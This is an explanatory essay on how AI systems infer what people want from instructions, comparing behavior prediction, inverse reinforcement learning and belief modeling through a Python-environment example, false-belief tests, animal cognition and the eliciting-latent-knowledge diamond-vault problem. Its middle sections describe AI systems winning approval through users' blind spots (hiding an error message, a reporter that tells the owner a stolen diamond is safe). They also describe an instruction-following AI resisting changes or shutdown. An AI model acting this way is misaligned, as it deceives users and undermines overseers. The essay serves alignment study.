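# Behavior Prediction and Belief Modeling as Ways for AI to Read Human Instructions

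## Instructions, beliefs and wants

An AI system that receives an instruction has to infer what the person wants from what they said. It can do this by predicting what the person will do, say or approve of, or by modeling what the person believes about the world and working out what they want given those beliefs. The two approaches differ when the person is mistaken. Suppose a user runs a Python program and gets a ModuleNotFoundError, which means Python cannot find a package (a bundle of ready-made code) that the program needs. The user believes the package is missing and asks an AI agent to reinstall it, but the package is already on the machine. Programmers often keep several Python environments, each with its own packages, and this program is running in the wrong one.

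*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses this case to show how an agent can follow an instruction without helping the person who gave it. An agent that follows the request literally repeats an installation that had already worked. This fits the user's belief, but the program still does not run.

### An instruction is an action

Ruan and colleagues treat an instruction as an action the user takes based on a mental picture of the problem, which may be wrong. The instruction depends on both what the user wants and what the user believes. A user who wanted the same working program but suspected the environment was at fault would have asked the agent to switch environments. A user who held the same belief, that the package was missing, but had little use for it would have asked the agent to remove it from the code.

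An *observation* is what a person can see of the situation, in this case only the error message. A *belief* is what the person takes to be true, which may go well beyond the observation. A *belief-reality mismatch* occurs when a request rests on a false assumption about the situation. A *reward function* scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and a *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation.

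If people always followed the best policy for their own reward function, their choices would be easy to interpret. They slip, so researchers usually model them as *Boltzmann-rational*: they choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a formula for the probability that a person picks option $c$. In simpler notation than theirs, it is

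$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta V(c)}}{\sum_{k} e^{\beta V(k)}}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the reward of the behavior that follows from option $c$, and the sum runs over every option $k$ that the person could have chosen. A sentence such as "reinstall the package" has no reward of its own, but what the agent does on hearing it has. The number $\beta$ sets how reliable the person is. At zero the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the choice approaches the best option every time. (Some papers divide by $\beta$ instead, which turns the scale around.)

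Suppose a working program is worth 2 to the user, a broken one is worth 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The user can ask to reinstall the package or to switch environments. A user who believes the package is missing expects 2 from reinstalling and 0 from switching, and so asks to reinstall with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^0)$, or about 88%. A user with the same want and the same $\beta$ who knows where the package is expects the reverse, and asks to reinstall about 12% of the time.

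If the Boltzmann formula uses the true values, no choice of $\beta$ can make the worse option more likely than the better one; noise can at most make them equally likely. A false belief can make the worse option more likely, so it matters whose values go into the exponent. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), for example, uses the agent's own current estimate of the reward, and has to assume separately that the estimate improves over time, because the formula does not describe learning. The formula is also not the only plausible account of noisy choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to random-utility models, common in marketing research, in which a person's values vary randomly and the person picks the option with the highest value at the time.

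Under the formula, an instruction also carries information beyond its literal content because the person could have said something else. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that hears "Do not go into the water". Standing still would satisfy the order, but a person who wanted that would have said so. The robot can work this out by comparing the sentence with others the person could have said.

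### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

People constantly read one another this way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) gives the example of a woman rummaging in her purse. An onlooker supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in there. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others *theory of mind*.

The classic test of whether children understand false beliefs dates from 1983, when the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a story about a boy called Maxi. Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The children are then asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. Four- and five-year-olds often answer correctly that he will look in the cupboard, while three-year-olds typically choose the drawer,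 where the chocolate is. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies of such tasks and found the same course of development across countries and versions of the test: children start below chance and end above it. The younger children score below chance because they answer from the facts, as if Maxi knew them too, rather than guessing.

Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, explain why the belief must be false, an argument that goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others. If the chocolate is where Maxi thinks it is, a child can predict where he will look from the location of the chocolate alone, without considering what he believes. Predicting from his belief gives a different answer only when that belief is false. Similarly, while users have their facts right, an AI system that models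 their beliefs when reading instructions and one that ignores them will mostly behave alike, so a record of good service will not show which one is running.

Bloom and German wrote to warn against relying too heavily on the test. Three-year-olds also fail a version that uses a photograph of a scene that has since changed. Nobody holds a false belief in that version, so some of the difficulty comes from something other than understanding false beliefs. Children also show that they understand something about other minds well before they pass the test. In a 1996 study by Daniela O'Neill, two-year-olds who needed a parent's help to reach a toy named it and gestured toward it more often if the parent had not seen where it went. Bloom and German conclude that success on the test is informative but failure may not be.

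Helping Maxi also takes more than passing the test. A child passes by predicting where Maxi will search for the chocolate. If Maxi asks someone to fetch it from the cupboard, a good helper has to recognize that he falsely believes it is there, understand that he wants the chocolate, and go to the drawer instead.

### Three ways to read the request

*Behavior prediction* means learning what a person will do, say or approve of in a situation, without an explicit account of what they believe. In the Python case, a system that predicts the user's next action will run the installation command, since the user was about to do that. A system that predicts approval will produce the reply it expects the user to rate well, which depends on when the user rates it. A report that the package has been reinstalled should get a good rating from users who rate it as soon as they read it, but users who run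 the program again first will give a higher rating to switching the environment. Behavior prediction can therefore arrive at the right action without representing the user's belief, provided that the people supplying the data eventually found out what had gone wrong.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring a person's reward function from their actions. The system looks for the want that best explains the request, then serves that want by whatever means work. Programmers were already building "Do What I Mean" systems, meant to act on what people mean, by 1970. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) supports this approach with a proof. When a person's orders are imperfect, a robot that correctly infers the person's preferences from those orders and acts on its best estimate earns at least as much reward for the person as a robot that simply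 obeys. But the person in this model gives orders based on the true state of the world and errs only through random slips. The Python user errs in a different way. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) observes that most IRL methods assume the person correctly understands how actions work.

Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that the system starts out 90% sure that the user wants a working program and allows a 10% chance that the user wants a fresh copy of the package for its own sake. A user who wants the fresh copy would ask for a reinstallation 88% of the time. A user who wants a working program *and knows the facts* would do so 12% of the time. By Bayes' rule, which reweights each hypothesis by how well it predicted the evidence, one request raises the probability that the user wants a fresh copy from 10% to 45%. The system may still switch the environment.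 But if the user repeats the request and the system counts it as a second independent choice, the probability rises to 86%, and the system reinstalls the package for a user who has no interest in a fresh copy.

*Belief modeling* represents what the person takes to be true, separately from what is true and from what they want. Its Bayesian form, called Bayesian theory of mind, infers beliefs and goals together by finding the combination that best explains what the person did or said. Suppose the system assumes that, of the users who see this error and want a working program, four in five believe the package is missing. An ordinary user would then be likely to make this request, so the probability of the fresh-copy hypothesis rises only from 10% to 12%. The system assigns about 85% probability to the user wanting the program to run and believing the package is missing. It can then compare that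 belief with what is on the machine, find the mismatch, switch to the right environment and tell the user why.

The good result depends on the "four in five" figure, which came from outside the conversation. A system that too readily assumes users have false beliefs will override requests they meant, such as a request to reinstall a package that really is corrupt. Asking the user is often sensible but does not solve the problem, because anyone who thinks the package is missing will say yes to "Shall I reinstall the package?" A useful question would mention the environment, but to ask it the system must already suspect where the user has gone wrong.

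An AI that models people's beliefs need not correct every false one. In *MindHelper* (2026), a set of tasks for household robots, a man named David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot should stay silent as long as his mistake does no harm. Once the mistake keeps him from finding the apple, the robot takes it out of the refrigerator and hands it to him.

### Blind spots and their exploitation

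A person's *blind spot* is something that matters to what they want but that they cannot observe or are wrong about. For the Python user, it is the active environment. *Exploiting a blind spot* means gaining a person's approval or compliance through what they miss or get wrong, instead of by doing what they want.

If an agent reinstalls the package and the user reruns the program and sees the same error, the agent has failed but hasn't exploited anything, because it gained no approval. If the user reads "installation successful" and gives the agent full marks without rerunning the program, the agent has gained approval through the user's blind spot. An agent could do worse by editing the program to skip the missing package and hide the error message. The user would be pleased to see the error gone, but the program still wouldn't do what it needed the package for.

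None of this requires intent. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) explains that when human evaluators cannot fully understand what an AI system did, their feedback may push the system toward behavior they believe is good, possibly at the expense of what is actually good. If hiding the error message fools raters, training that favors highly rated behavior will favor hiding it, whether or not anything in the system represents the raters as fooled.

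### What a system represents and what it maximizes

Knowing what an AI system represents about a user does not settle what its training pushes it to maximize, or vice versa. The system might or might not track what the user believes separately from the facts. In either case, its training might push it to maximize predicted approval or the satisfaction of an inferred want.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way of training language models, developers collect human ratings of a model's outputs, train a predictor of those ratings, and then train the model to produce outputs that the predictor scores highly. Judged by its objective, which is approval, RLHF is behavior prediction, but the resulting model may still represent beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, argue against inferring what a model can represent from how simple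 its training objective is. Developers first train language models only to predict the next piece of text, yet researchers have found internal units that respond to specific concepts and circuits that carry out reasoning in several steps. A model under pressure to predict ratings could likewise come to represent what raters believe, because their beliefs affect how they rate.

In the Python case, such a model correctly represents that the user thinks the package is missing. This representation helps it find and explain the fault if its training rewards getting the program to run. But if its training rewards the user's immediate approval, the representation helps it pick the reply that will look best to a user with that belief, which is a report of a successful installation.

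## Predicting what a person will do or say

A system that predicts behavior learns $P(b \mid s)$, the probability of each behavior $b$ in each situation $s$, from many examples that pair a situation with what a person did in it. The formula has no term for what the person believes.

### What the system predicts

In *imitation*, $b$ is an action, and the system does whatever it predicts the person would do. It also copies the person's mistakes, which is sometimes the goal. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) separates simulating a student's performance from simulating how the student learns. To estimate how hard an exam question is, a simulator only has to reproduce the right answers and the typical errors. An automated tutor has to choose what to tell the student next, so it has to predict how the student will change in response.

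Other systems predict ratings. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) builds simulated users, which stand in for people while developers train an assistant. Some generate only the user's next message, while others also generate a hidden evaluation of the assistant, such as a rating. By one measure the message-only simulators reproduced users' feedback slightly better, but the ratings were very useful for training assistants.

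A system can also predict how a person would answer a question. If someone asks the Python user from the earlier example whether the package is on the machine, the user will answer "no". A system that correctly predicts this and gives "no" as its own answer will be wrong, because the package is on the machine.

Finally, a system can learn what people usually mean by what they say. Seth Herd (2024) proposes this approach for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*. The AI's only goal would be to follow the instructions of the people in charge of it, as they meant them, and to check with them before doing anything consequential. It would not try to work out what they want deep down. Herd compares it to a good employee, who would not clear the boss's calendar for a month on a guess that the boss needs a vacation. This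 is attractive because nobody has to specify human values before building the system, and people can correct it as they go.

In the Python case, users who say "reinstall the package" usually mean just that, so such a system would reinstall it, or ask first and be told "yes". In a later essay, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd suggests having the AI forecast the outcome of major requests before carrying them out. The system could then catch the mistake by forecasting that the error would return after the reinstallation. But this requires predicting what the computer will do, and knowing what users usually mean doesn't help with that.

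Herd's later essay mostly lists problems with the proposal. An AI that cares above all about its latest instruction has a reason to stop anyone from changing that instruction. If it instead cares most about its next instruction, it has a reason to avoid being shut down, since it cannot receive one while off. One reader of the essay argued that an AI serving a single user must also weigh harm to everyone else, which requires understanding human values. Another doubted that the proposal avoids the problem of values at all, because following instructions perfectly, as the person means them, may amount to sharing the person's values.

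### The diamond in the vault

These forms of prediction do the most damage when the system has information that the person lacks. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explore this with a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of alignment.

An AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. Its plans are too complicated for the owner to follow, but the owner can watch the room through a camera. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, uses the footage so far and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge whether predicted videos look good, and a model learns to predict their judgments. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video this model rates highly.

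This search can go wrong because a plan that puts a perfect picture of the diamond in front of the camera looks as good as a plan that keeps the diamond safe. But to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken the real one, the predictor must somehow take the picture into account. So the information is inside the AI, and the owner needs a way to get it out.

Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a second model, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train it on easy cases, where they are confident about what happened, and hope it will also answer truthfully in hard ones.

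To see what the reporter might learn, the authors suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables linked by probabilities, but with different variables. The human's network might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's might instead record what is at each point in space. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the human's: it checks which points the diamond occupies and reports whether they lie inside the vault. A *human simulator* takes only the predicted video and the actions, and works out what a human who saw them would conclude. If $z$ is the predictor's internal state, $v$ the video, $a$ the actions and $q$ the question, the two reporters compute

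$$\text{direct translator: } \mathrm{Answer}(q,\, T(z)) \qquad \text{human simulator: } \mathrm{Answer}(q,\, H(v, a))$$

Here $T$ translates from the predictor's variables to the human's, and $H$ is the human's own reasoning from what is visible. Their answers to "Is the diamond in the room?" might be:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
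| The diamond stays where it is | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a crooked photograph | An obvious photograph | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake | The diamond | None: too hard to label | No | Yes |

Only the first three rows can go into the training data, and the two reporters give the same answers on them. Their training error is therefore the same, and the labels give no reason to prefer the translator. If a case like the last row gets in and a fooled human labels it "yes", the labels favor the simulator. An AI that then searches for plans to which the simulator answers "yes" is again searching for good fakes.

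Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an AI honest if it reports whatever it considers most probable. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that the AI can learn, every AI that performs as well as possible by that feedback under any change of circumstances gives the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, a training method that does not favor one equally capable AI over another may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

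The second theorem rules out a guarantee but does not establish how often training would go wrong. It covers only methods that judge an AI by its behavior, so a method that looks at how the AI computes its answers could still tell the two reporters apart.

### Attempts to tell the reporters apart

Christiano and colleagues test training methods with a game. One side proposes a method, and the other describes a possible world in which that method produces a human simulator. The world can be unlikely, because the goal is a method that works even in the worst case.

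One idea is to get better labels by having a person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator knows what happened and can label the video correctly, so a reporter that copies the viewers will get some answers wrong. But a reporter could instead copy an ideally careful viewer, who checks for every trick a human operator might think of. This reporter would match the labels and still miss a trick that depends on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training assistants that can explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more computing power than training the predictor.

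*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers a penalty on computation, which might favor the translator over the human simulator. The simulator has to reconstruct a whole chain of human reasoning to answer one question, while the translator only looks up a result that the predictor already has. However, the translator needs more computation as the predictor's network grows, and the simulator may not. With a large enough predictor, simulating a person could take less computation than translating. The report describes this counterexample as less discouraging than the others, because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done.

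Another penalty uses the order of events. The predictor has to compute that the thief takes the diamond before it can compute what the camera shows afterward, so a reporter is penalized for waiting for the final video. The counterexample is a thief who rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft may or may not happen. A reporter could then avoid the penalty by answering early from the owner's future belief.

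In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. One family of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary between worlds that look identical on camera, as a translator's answers would. A bad reporter can meet that test by varying its answers at random.

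Another proposal was that trainers could enforce continuity by penalizing answers that flip suddenly. In a series of thefts, a screen showing a fake image might go up in front of the camera faster each time, until it goes up between two frames and can't be detected. The simulator's answer then flips from "no" to "yes", while the translator's stays at "no". But the predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting "not" into a sentence barely changes the predictor's state but greatly changes what it describes, so the translator's answers would also flip suddenly.

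Many of these counterexamples work only if simulating a person is easier than translating the predictor's network. It is not known how often that would be true of real systems. Christiano and colleagues thought in 2021 that language models might mostly use human concepts, which would make translation easy, or might do part of their reasoning in ways that have no short explanation.

### Where the problem stands in 2026

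No one has found a training method that reliably produces the direct translator. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic still listed eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

Some researchers search inside a model for a signal of truth, using either no labels or labels only for easy questions. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods on cases where something else stands out more than truth. In one test, a language model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a math problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The methods did worse than without the character. On statements by politicians, most methods picked up political leaning when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Combining methods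 sometimes helped, but none was reliable. The experiments used fairly small models, so they show how the methods can fail but not how often they would fail on the strongest systems.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) accept that a model will learn to please its evaluator, and they try to use this tendency. During training they tell the model what kind of evaluator it faces, and afterward they describe a better evaluator than any it has met. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct, and a label stated how much the evaluator rewarded agreement with the user. When the researchers then described an evaluator who gave no credit for agreeing with wrong answers, the model endorsed wrong answers 22% of the time, compared with 48% after the same training without labels.

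The model learned to follow the label in six of nine training runs, a split that the average hides. The better evaluator was also not much different from those in training. For part of the training range, calling a wrong answer wrong already earned more reward than agreeing with it, so the model had been rewarded for honesty. A vault owner would have to describe an evaluator who detects every fake, and would have no such cases to train the model on.

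The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now works mainly on explaining a network's behavior from its internal structure. It hopes to use these explanations to predict when a model's good behavior will break down. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes distinguishing "make the world good" from "make the user think the world is good" as a real technical problem that ARC has yet to tackle. ARC has mostly set aside an older plan to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons. Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he puts the chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

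### Does good prediction require modeling beliefs?

So far behavior prediction and belief modeling have looked like alternatives. One argument holds that they converge, because a good enough predictor has to model beliefs:

1. What people do depends on what they believe, as well as on what they want and what situation they are in.
2. So two people with the same wants in the same situation will sometimes act differently because they believe different things.
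3. A predictor that is accurate about both people must make different predictions for them, so its internal state must differ between the two cases.
4. An internal state that varies with a person's belief and shapes the prediction is a model of that belief.

The Python example supports premises 1 and 2, since the false belief alone raised the chance of a request to reinstall from 12% to 88%. Premise 3 holds only if the predictor also has some evidence of which user it is dealing with. If it has only the error message, and four in five users believe the package is missing, its best estimate of the chance of a request to reinstall is $0.8 \times 0.88 + 0.2 \times 0.12$, or about 73%. That figure will be right on average, and a predictor can learn it by counting requests, without representing anyone's belief.

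A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which Friedl and colleagues build on, gives premise 3 some support. An agent that performs optimally however its environment changes must have learned the environment's causal structure. People's beliefs help cause what they do, so an agent that had to predict people under every such change would have to learn how beliefs work, but no real system performs optimally under every change.

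Premise 4 is the weakest. The rule "people look for an object where they last saw it" gives the right answer on many false-belief tests. In the story of Maxi and the chocolate, for example, Maxi last saw the chocolate in the cupboard, so the rule predicts that he will look there. A system that follows the rule has an internal state that varies with Maxi's belief, but the state records only where he last saw the chocolate, not where he thinks it is.

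The rule fails when a belief comes from another source. If Maxi's sister tells him that their mother moved the chocolate to the drawer, he will look in the drawer, although he last saw it in the cupboard. The Python user never saw the package anywhere and inferred from an error message that it was missing. A designer can add a rule for each case, but the list grows quickly because each source of a belief can affect many behaviors, such as where people search, what they ask for, and what surprises them. With ten sources and ten behaviors, connecting each source directly to each behavior would take a hundred links. A system that first works out the belief and then predicts behavior from it needs only twenty. It can also handle a new source by learning one link instead of ten.

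So the argument shows that modeling beliefs is an efficient way to predict people across varied situations, but not that every good predictor does it. *TellOnce* (2026) offers a small example of good prediction with a weaker grasp of reasons. Its simulated users predicted when each of five AI researchers would correct a coding agent, scoring 0.906 out of 1 on F1, which counts both missed corrections and false alarms. But the simulated corrections reflected the same preference as the researcher's real correction only about 67% of the time. Matching a preference is a stricter test than matching timing, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, a developer who looked only at the timing score would overestimate how well the system understood the researchers.

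### Reading behavior or reading minds

Researchers who study animals have argued over the same question for decades. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes how David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in 1978 whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. They showed pictures of people struggling with problems, such as a door that would not open, to a chimpanzee trained to use symbols. They then let her choose among other pictures that might suggest a solution, such as a key. She did reasonably well, but she was only one animal, and she might just have associated keys with doors.

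*On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* recounts later experiments in which chimpanzees competed for food. When a low-ranking chimpanzee sees food being hidden and knows that a dominant rival did not see it, it prefers to go for that food. It seems to take into account what the rival has seen. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk objected that such experiments cannot establish whether it does. A chimpanzee that infers "he saw the food" has to infer it from something observable, such as which way the rival was facing. A rule that predicts the rival's next move directly from its posture gives the same prediction without referring to what the rival saw.

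Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, reviewing thirty years of evidence in 2008, thought this too skeptical. They wrote that chimpanzees "clearly do not just perceive the surface behavior of others" (quoted in *The Social Brain Is Not Enough*), but credited them only with a theory of mind in a broad sense, and probably not with an understanding of false beliefs. In 2016, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues reported that great apes pass a false-belief test designed for infants, which tracks where the subject looks in anticipation. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, notes that researchers had thought no nonhuman animal could do this. However, apes could also look in the right place by using the rule about where someone last saw an object.

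Harder tests have given less clear results. In *Differing views*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2016) had chimpanzees compete for two food sticks of equal size, one of which looked bigger to the rival. The rival chose first, in secret, so the subject did best to avoid the stick that looked bigger to the rival. Chimpanzees and six-year-old children both picked that stick less often with a rival than without one. But without a rival, the children chose at random, while the chimpanzees preferred that stick. The chimpanzees may therefore have expected the rival to share their own preference, without considering how the sticks looked to the rival.

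A better design gives the subject private experience that no rule about other individuals' behavior could supply. For example, an animal could learn by trying an unfamiliar barrier whether it blocks the view. If the animal then expects others behind the barrier to see or not see accordingly, it must be using its own experience of seeing. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* (2024) reports a negative result for dogs, which does not tell us about apes. Similarly, a test of an AI system shows more when the user's false belief comes from a source that was absent from the training data.

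### Having the information and not using it

Even if the argument succeeds and strong predictors do model beliefs, they might use those models the way the human simulator does. It models in detail what the vault's owner will believe, and uses this to give the answer the owner would have reached alone. The predictor it is attached to contains the information that the diamond is gone, so the AI has everything needed to spot the owner's mistake, but it still tells the owner that the diamond is safe.

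There is evidence that language models can be in a similar position. Harris and colleagues cite experiments in which other researchers could tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement it had produced was true, even when the text was misleading. Herd makes the same distinction in designing an instruction-following AI, which can learn what people mean through prediction but must be separately engineered to act on what they mean.

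## Inverse reinforcement learning and mistakes read as wants

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what a person wants from their actions, which requires a model of how wants lead to actions. The usual models don't account for false beliefs, so IRL can misread a person's mistake as something they wanted.

### From behavior to a reward function

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for the best policy. Ng and Russell start from a policy, assume that it is the best one, and ask which reward functions would make it so. Suppose that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, and that reward depends only on the situation. A policy $\pi$ is then best if no other action leads, on average, to somewhere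 more valuable:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

Here $V(s')$ is the total reward the person can expect from $s'$ onward. Many reward functions meet this condition. A reward of zero everywhere meets it for any policy, because all actions then tie. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng narrowed the search by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the system only has to learn the weights. For a driver, the features might be speed, distance from other cars and staying in lane.

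Later methods assume only that people favor better actions. The most popular version is maximum causal entropy IRL, according to Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Entropy measures how spread out a person's choices are, and the model assumes that people maximize their reward plus a bonus for entropy. This leads to the Boltzmann formula, extended to sequences of actions. Reddy and colleagues write it as

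$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is what the person expects to gain by taking action $a$ in situation $s$. $T$ gives the probability of each result, $R$ is the reward, and the discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the system has watched the person take actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in situations $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the likelihood of a candidate reward function is

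$$L(R) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_R(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The system proposes a reward function, computes $Q$ and $V$, checks how probable they make the observed actions, and adjusts the reward to raise that probability.

The logarithm in $V$ makes options valuable in themselves. A street with two lunch places worth 1 each has a value of $\log(e^1 + e^1)$, or about 1.7, so the model predicts that people will prefer it to a street with a single place worth 1.5. A Boltzmann-rational person who judges each street by its best lunch would be more likely to choose the street with the single place.

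### Copying a route or learning its purpose

Imitation needs only a person's policy, meaning what they do in each situation. Suppose a man walks down Mill Street to a café every day, and then roadworks close the street. A system that copies his route has no example of what he does at the barrier, but one that has learned how much he values the café can plan another way there. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell, who argue for learning rewards because the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

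Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a developer who uses IRL only to copy a skill can accept a wrong reward function if the resulting behavior is right. But the reward function itself must be right if the goal is to learn what someone wants.

Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard models, a learned reward is not guaranteed to pick out the best policies after a change in how actions work, even if the model of the person is correct and the data are unlimited. If no route in the old town crossed a muddy field, a system cannot learn from the man's walks how much he minds mud, and it may plan a new route that goes straight through a muddy field.

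### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In standard IRL, the person acts and the system watches. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) turns this into a two-player game. The person and the robot both receive the reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state of the world $s$, the person's action $a^H$, the robot's action $a^R$, and a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the person wants. Only the person knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of $\theta$ and learns more by watching the person. Because they share one reward, the robot gains by learning $\theta$ and the person gains by teaching it, so nobody has to program either aim separately.

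A good teaching demonstration can look like a poor performance of the task. For example, someone who wants a robot to stay off a flowerbed might walk farther around it than necessary to make that clear. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes, however, that people may find it easier to do a task well than to teach it in the best way, because teaching requires them to think about how the robot learns.

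Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the fact that the person has full information to greatly reduce the computation needed to solve the game. This also let them drop the requirement that the person be perfectly rational. In their larger test problems, the simulated person acted in ways that taught the robot, and the robot earned more reward by interpreting those actions as teaching.

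But full information means that the person can see everything about the world that the robot can, so such a game can't represent the Python user, who doesn't know where the package is. Even an agent that shared the user's reward would assume that the user knew the package's location when asking to reinstall.

### The closed café

In the formulas above, the person's beliefs enter through $T$, the probabilities of what each action leads to. People choose actions based on what they believe $T$ to be, but standard IRL uses the true $T$.

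Suppose a man goes out for lunch and, nine times in ten, walks past an open noodle shop to a café, not knowing that the café has closed. (After one trip he would know, so treat every trip as his first.) The walk costs him nothing, a closed café is worth 0 to him, and he is Boltzmann-rational with a scale of 1. The odds of his choosing the café are then

$$\frac{P(\text{café})}{P(\text{noodles})} = e^{V_{\text{café}} - V_{\text{noodles}}} = 9, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V_{\text{café}} - V_{\text{noodles}} = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$$

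An IRL system that assumes he knows the facts sets $V_{\text{café}}$ to 0, since the café is closed. It then infers that noodles are worth about −2.2 to him, less than finding the café locked and getting no lunch. More trips like this would strengthen this inference. Assuming that he chooses more noisily would change the size of the estimate but not its sign.

A system that includes his belief puts the value of an *open* café in the formula. It can then infer from the data only that he values an open café about 2.2 more than noodles. He may love or hate noodles, and to find out, the system needs to see him choose between noodles and something else.

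Suppose he can also stay at home, which is worth 0, and for every day at home he goes to the noodle shop 5 times and to the café 45 times. If the model includes his belief, the estimated value is $\ln 5$ (about 1.6) for noodles and $\ln 45$ (about 3.8) for an open café. Since the café is closed, the system should take him to the noodle shop.

The system that assumes he knows the facts cannot fit these data with the value of reaching the closed café fixed at 0, because it then predicts that he will choose the café and his home equally often. If the designer lets the system learn that value, it fits the data perfectly by setting it to 3.8, and would then take him to the locked door.

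### False beliefs and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a system that allows for mistakes of this kind and for weakness of will. It describes a person by what they believe about the world, what they value, how noisily they choose, how steeply they discount the future, and whether they foresee their own temptations. It uses Bayes' rule to infer all of these together from the person's actions.

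They model temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward $d$ days away by $1 + kd$. If $k$ is 1, \$110 tomorrow is worth only \$55 today, so the person takes \$100 now. But \$110 in 31 days is worth \$3.44 today and \$100 in 30 days only \$3.23, so a month ahead the same person plans to wait for the \$110. On day 30, the person changes their mind and takes the \$100. A *naive* person does not expect this change, while a *sophisticated* person expects it and takes precautions.

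Evans and colleagues tested the system on walks around a small map with two donut stores, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. Alice sets off for the vegetarian café by the shortest path, passes a donut store and goes in. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids this store. She may have been avoiding temptation. But if the noodle shop has closed, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed, and then settled for the café. The system allows for both explanations, and counts the walk as evidence about her taste for noodles only to the extent that she thought the noodle shop was open.

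The researchers then asked people to explain the same walks. When 120 participants knew that the walker had the facts right and usually preferred the vegetarian café, they rated temptation as the best explanation. Another 71 participants, who did not know what the walker knew, wrote their own explanations. They gave false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, and the system's three leading explanations for each walk matched theirs.

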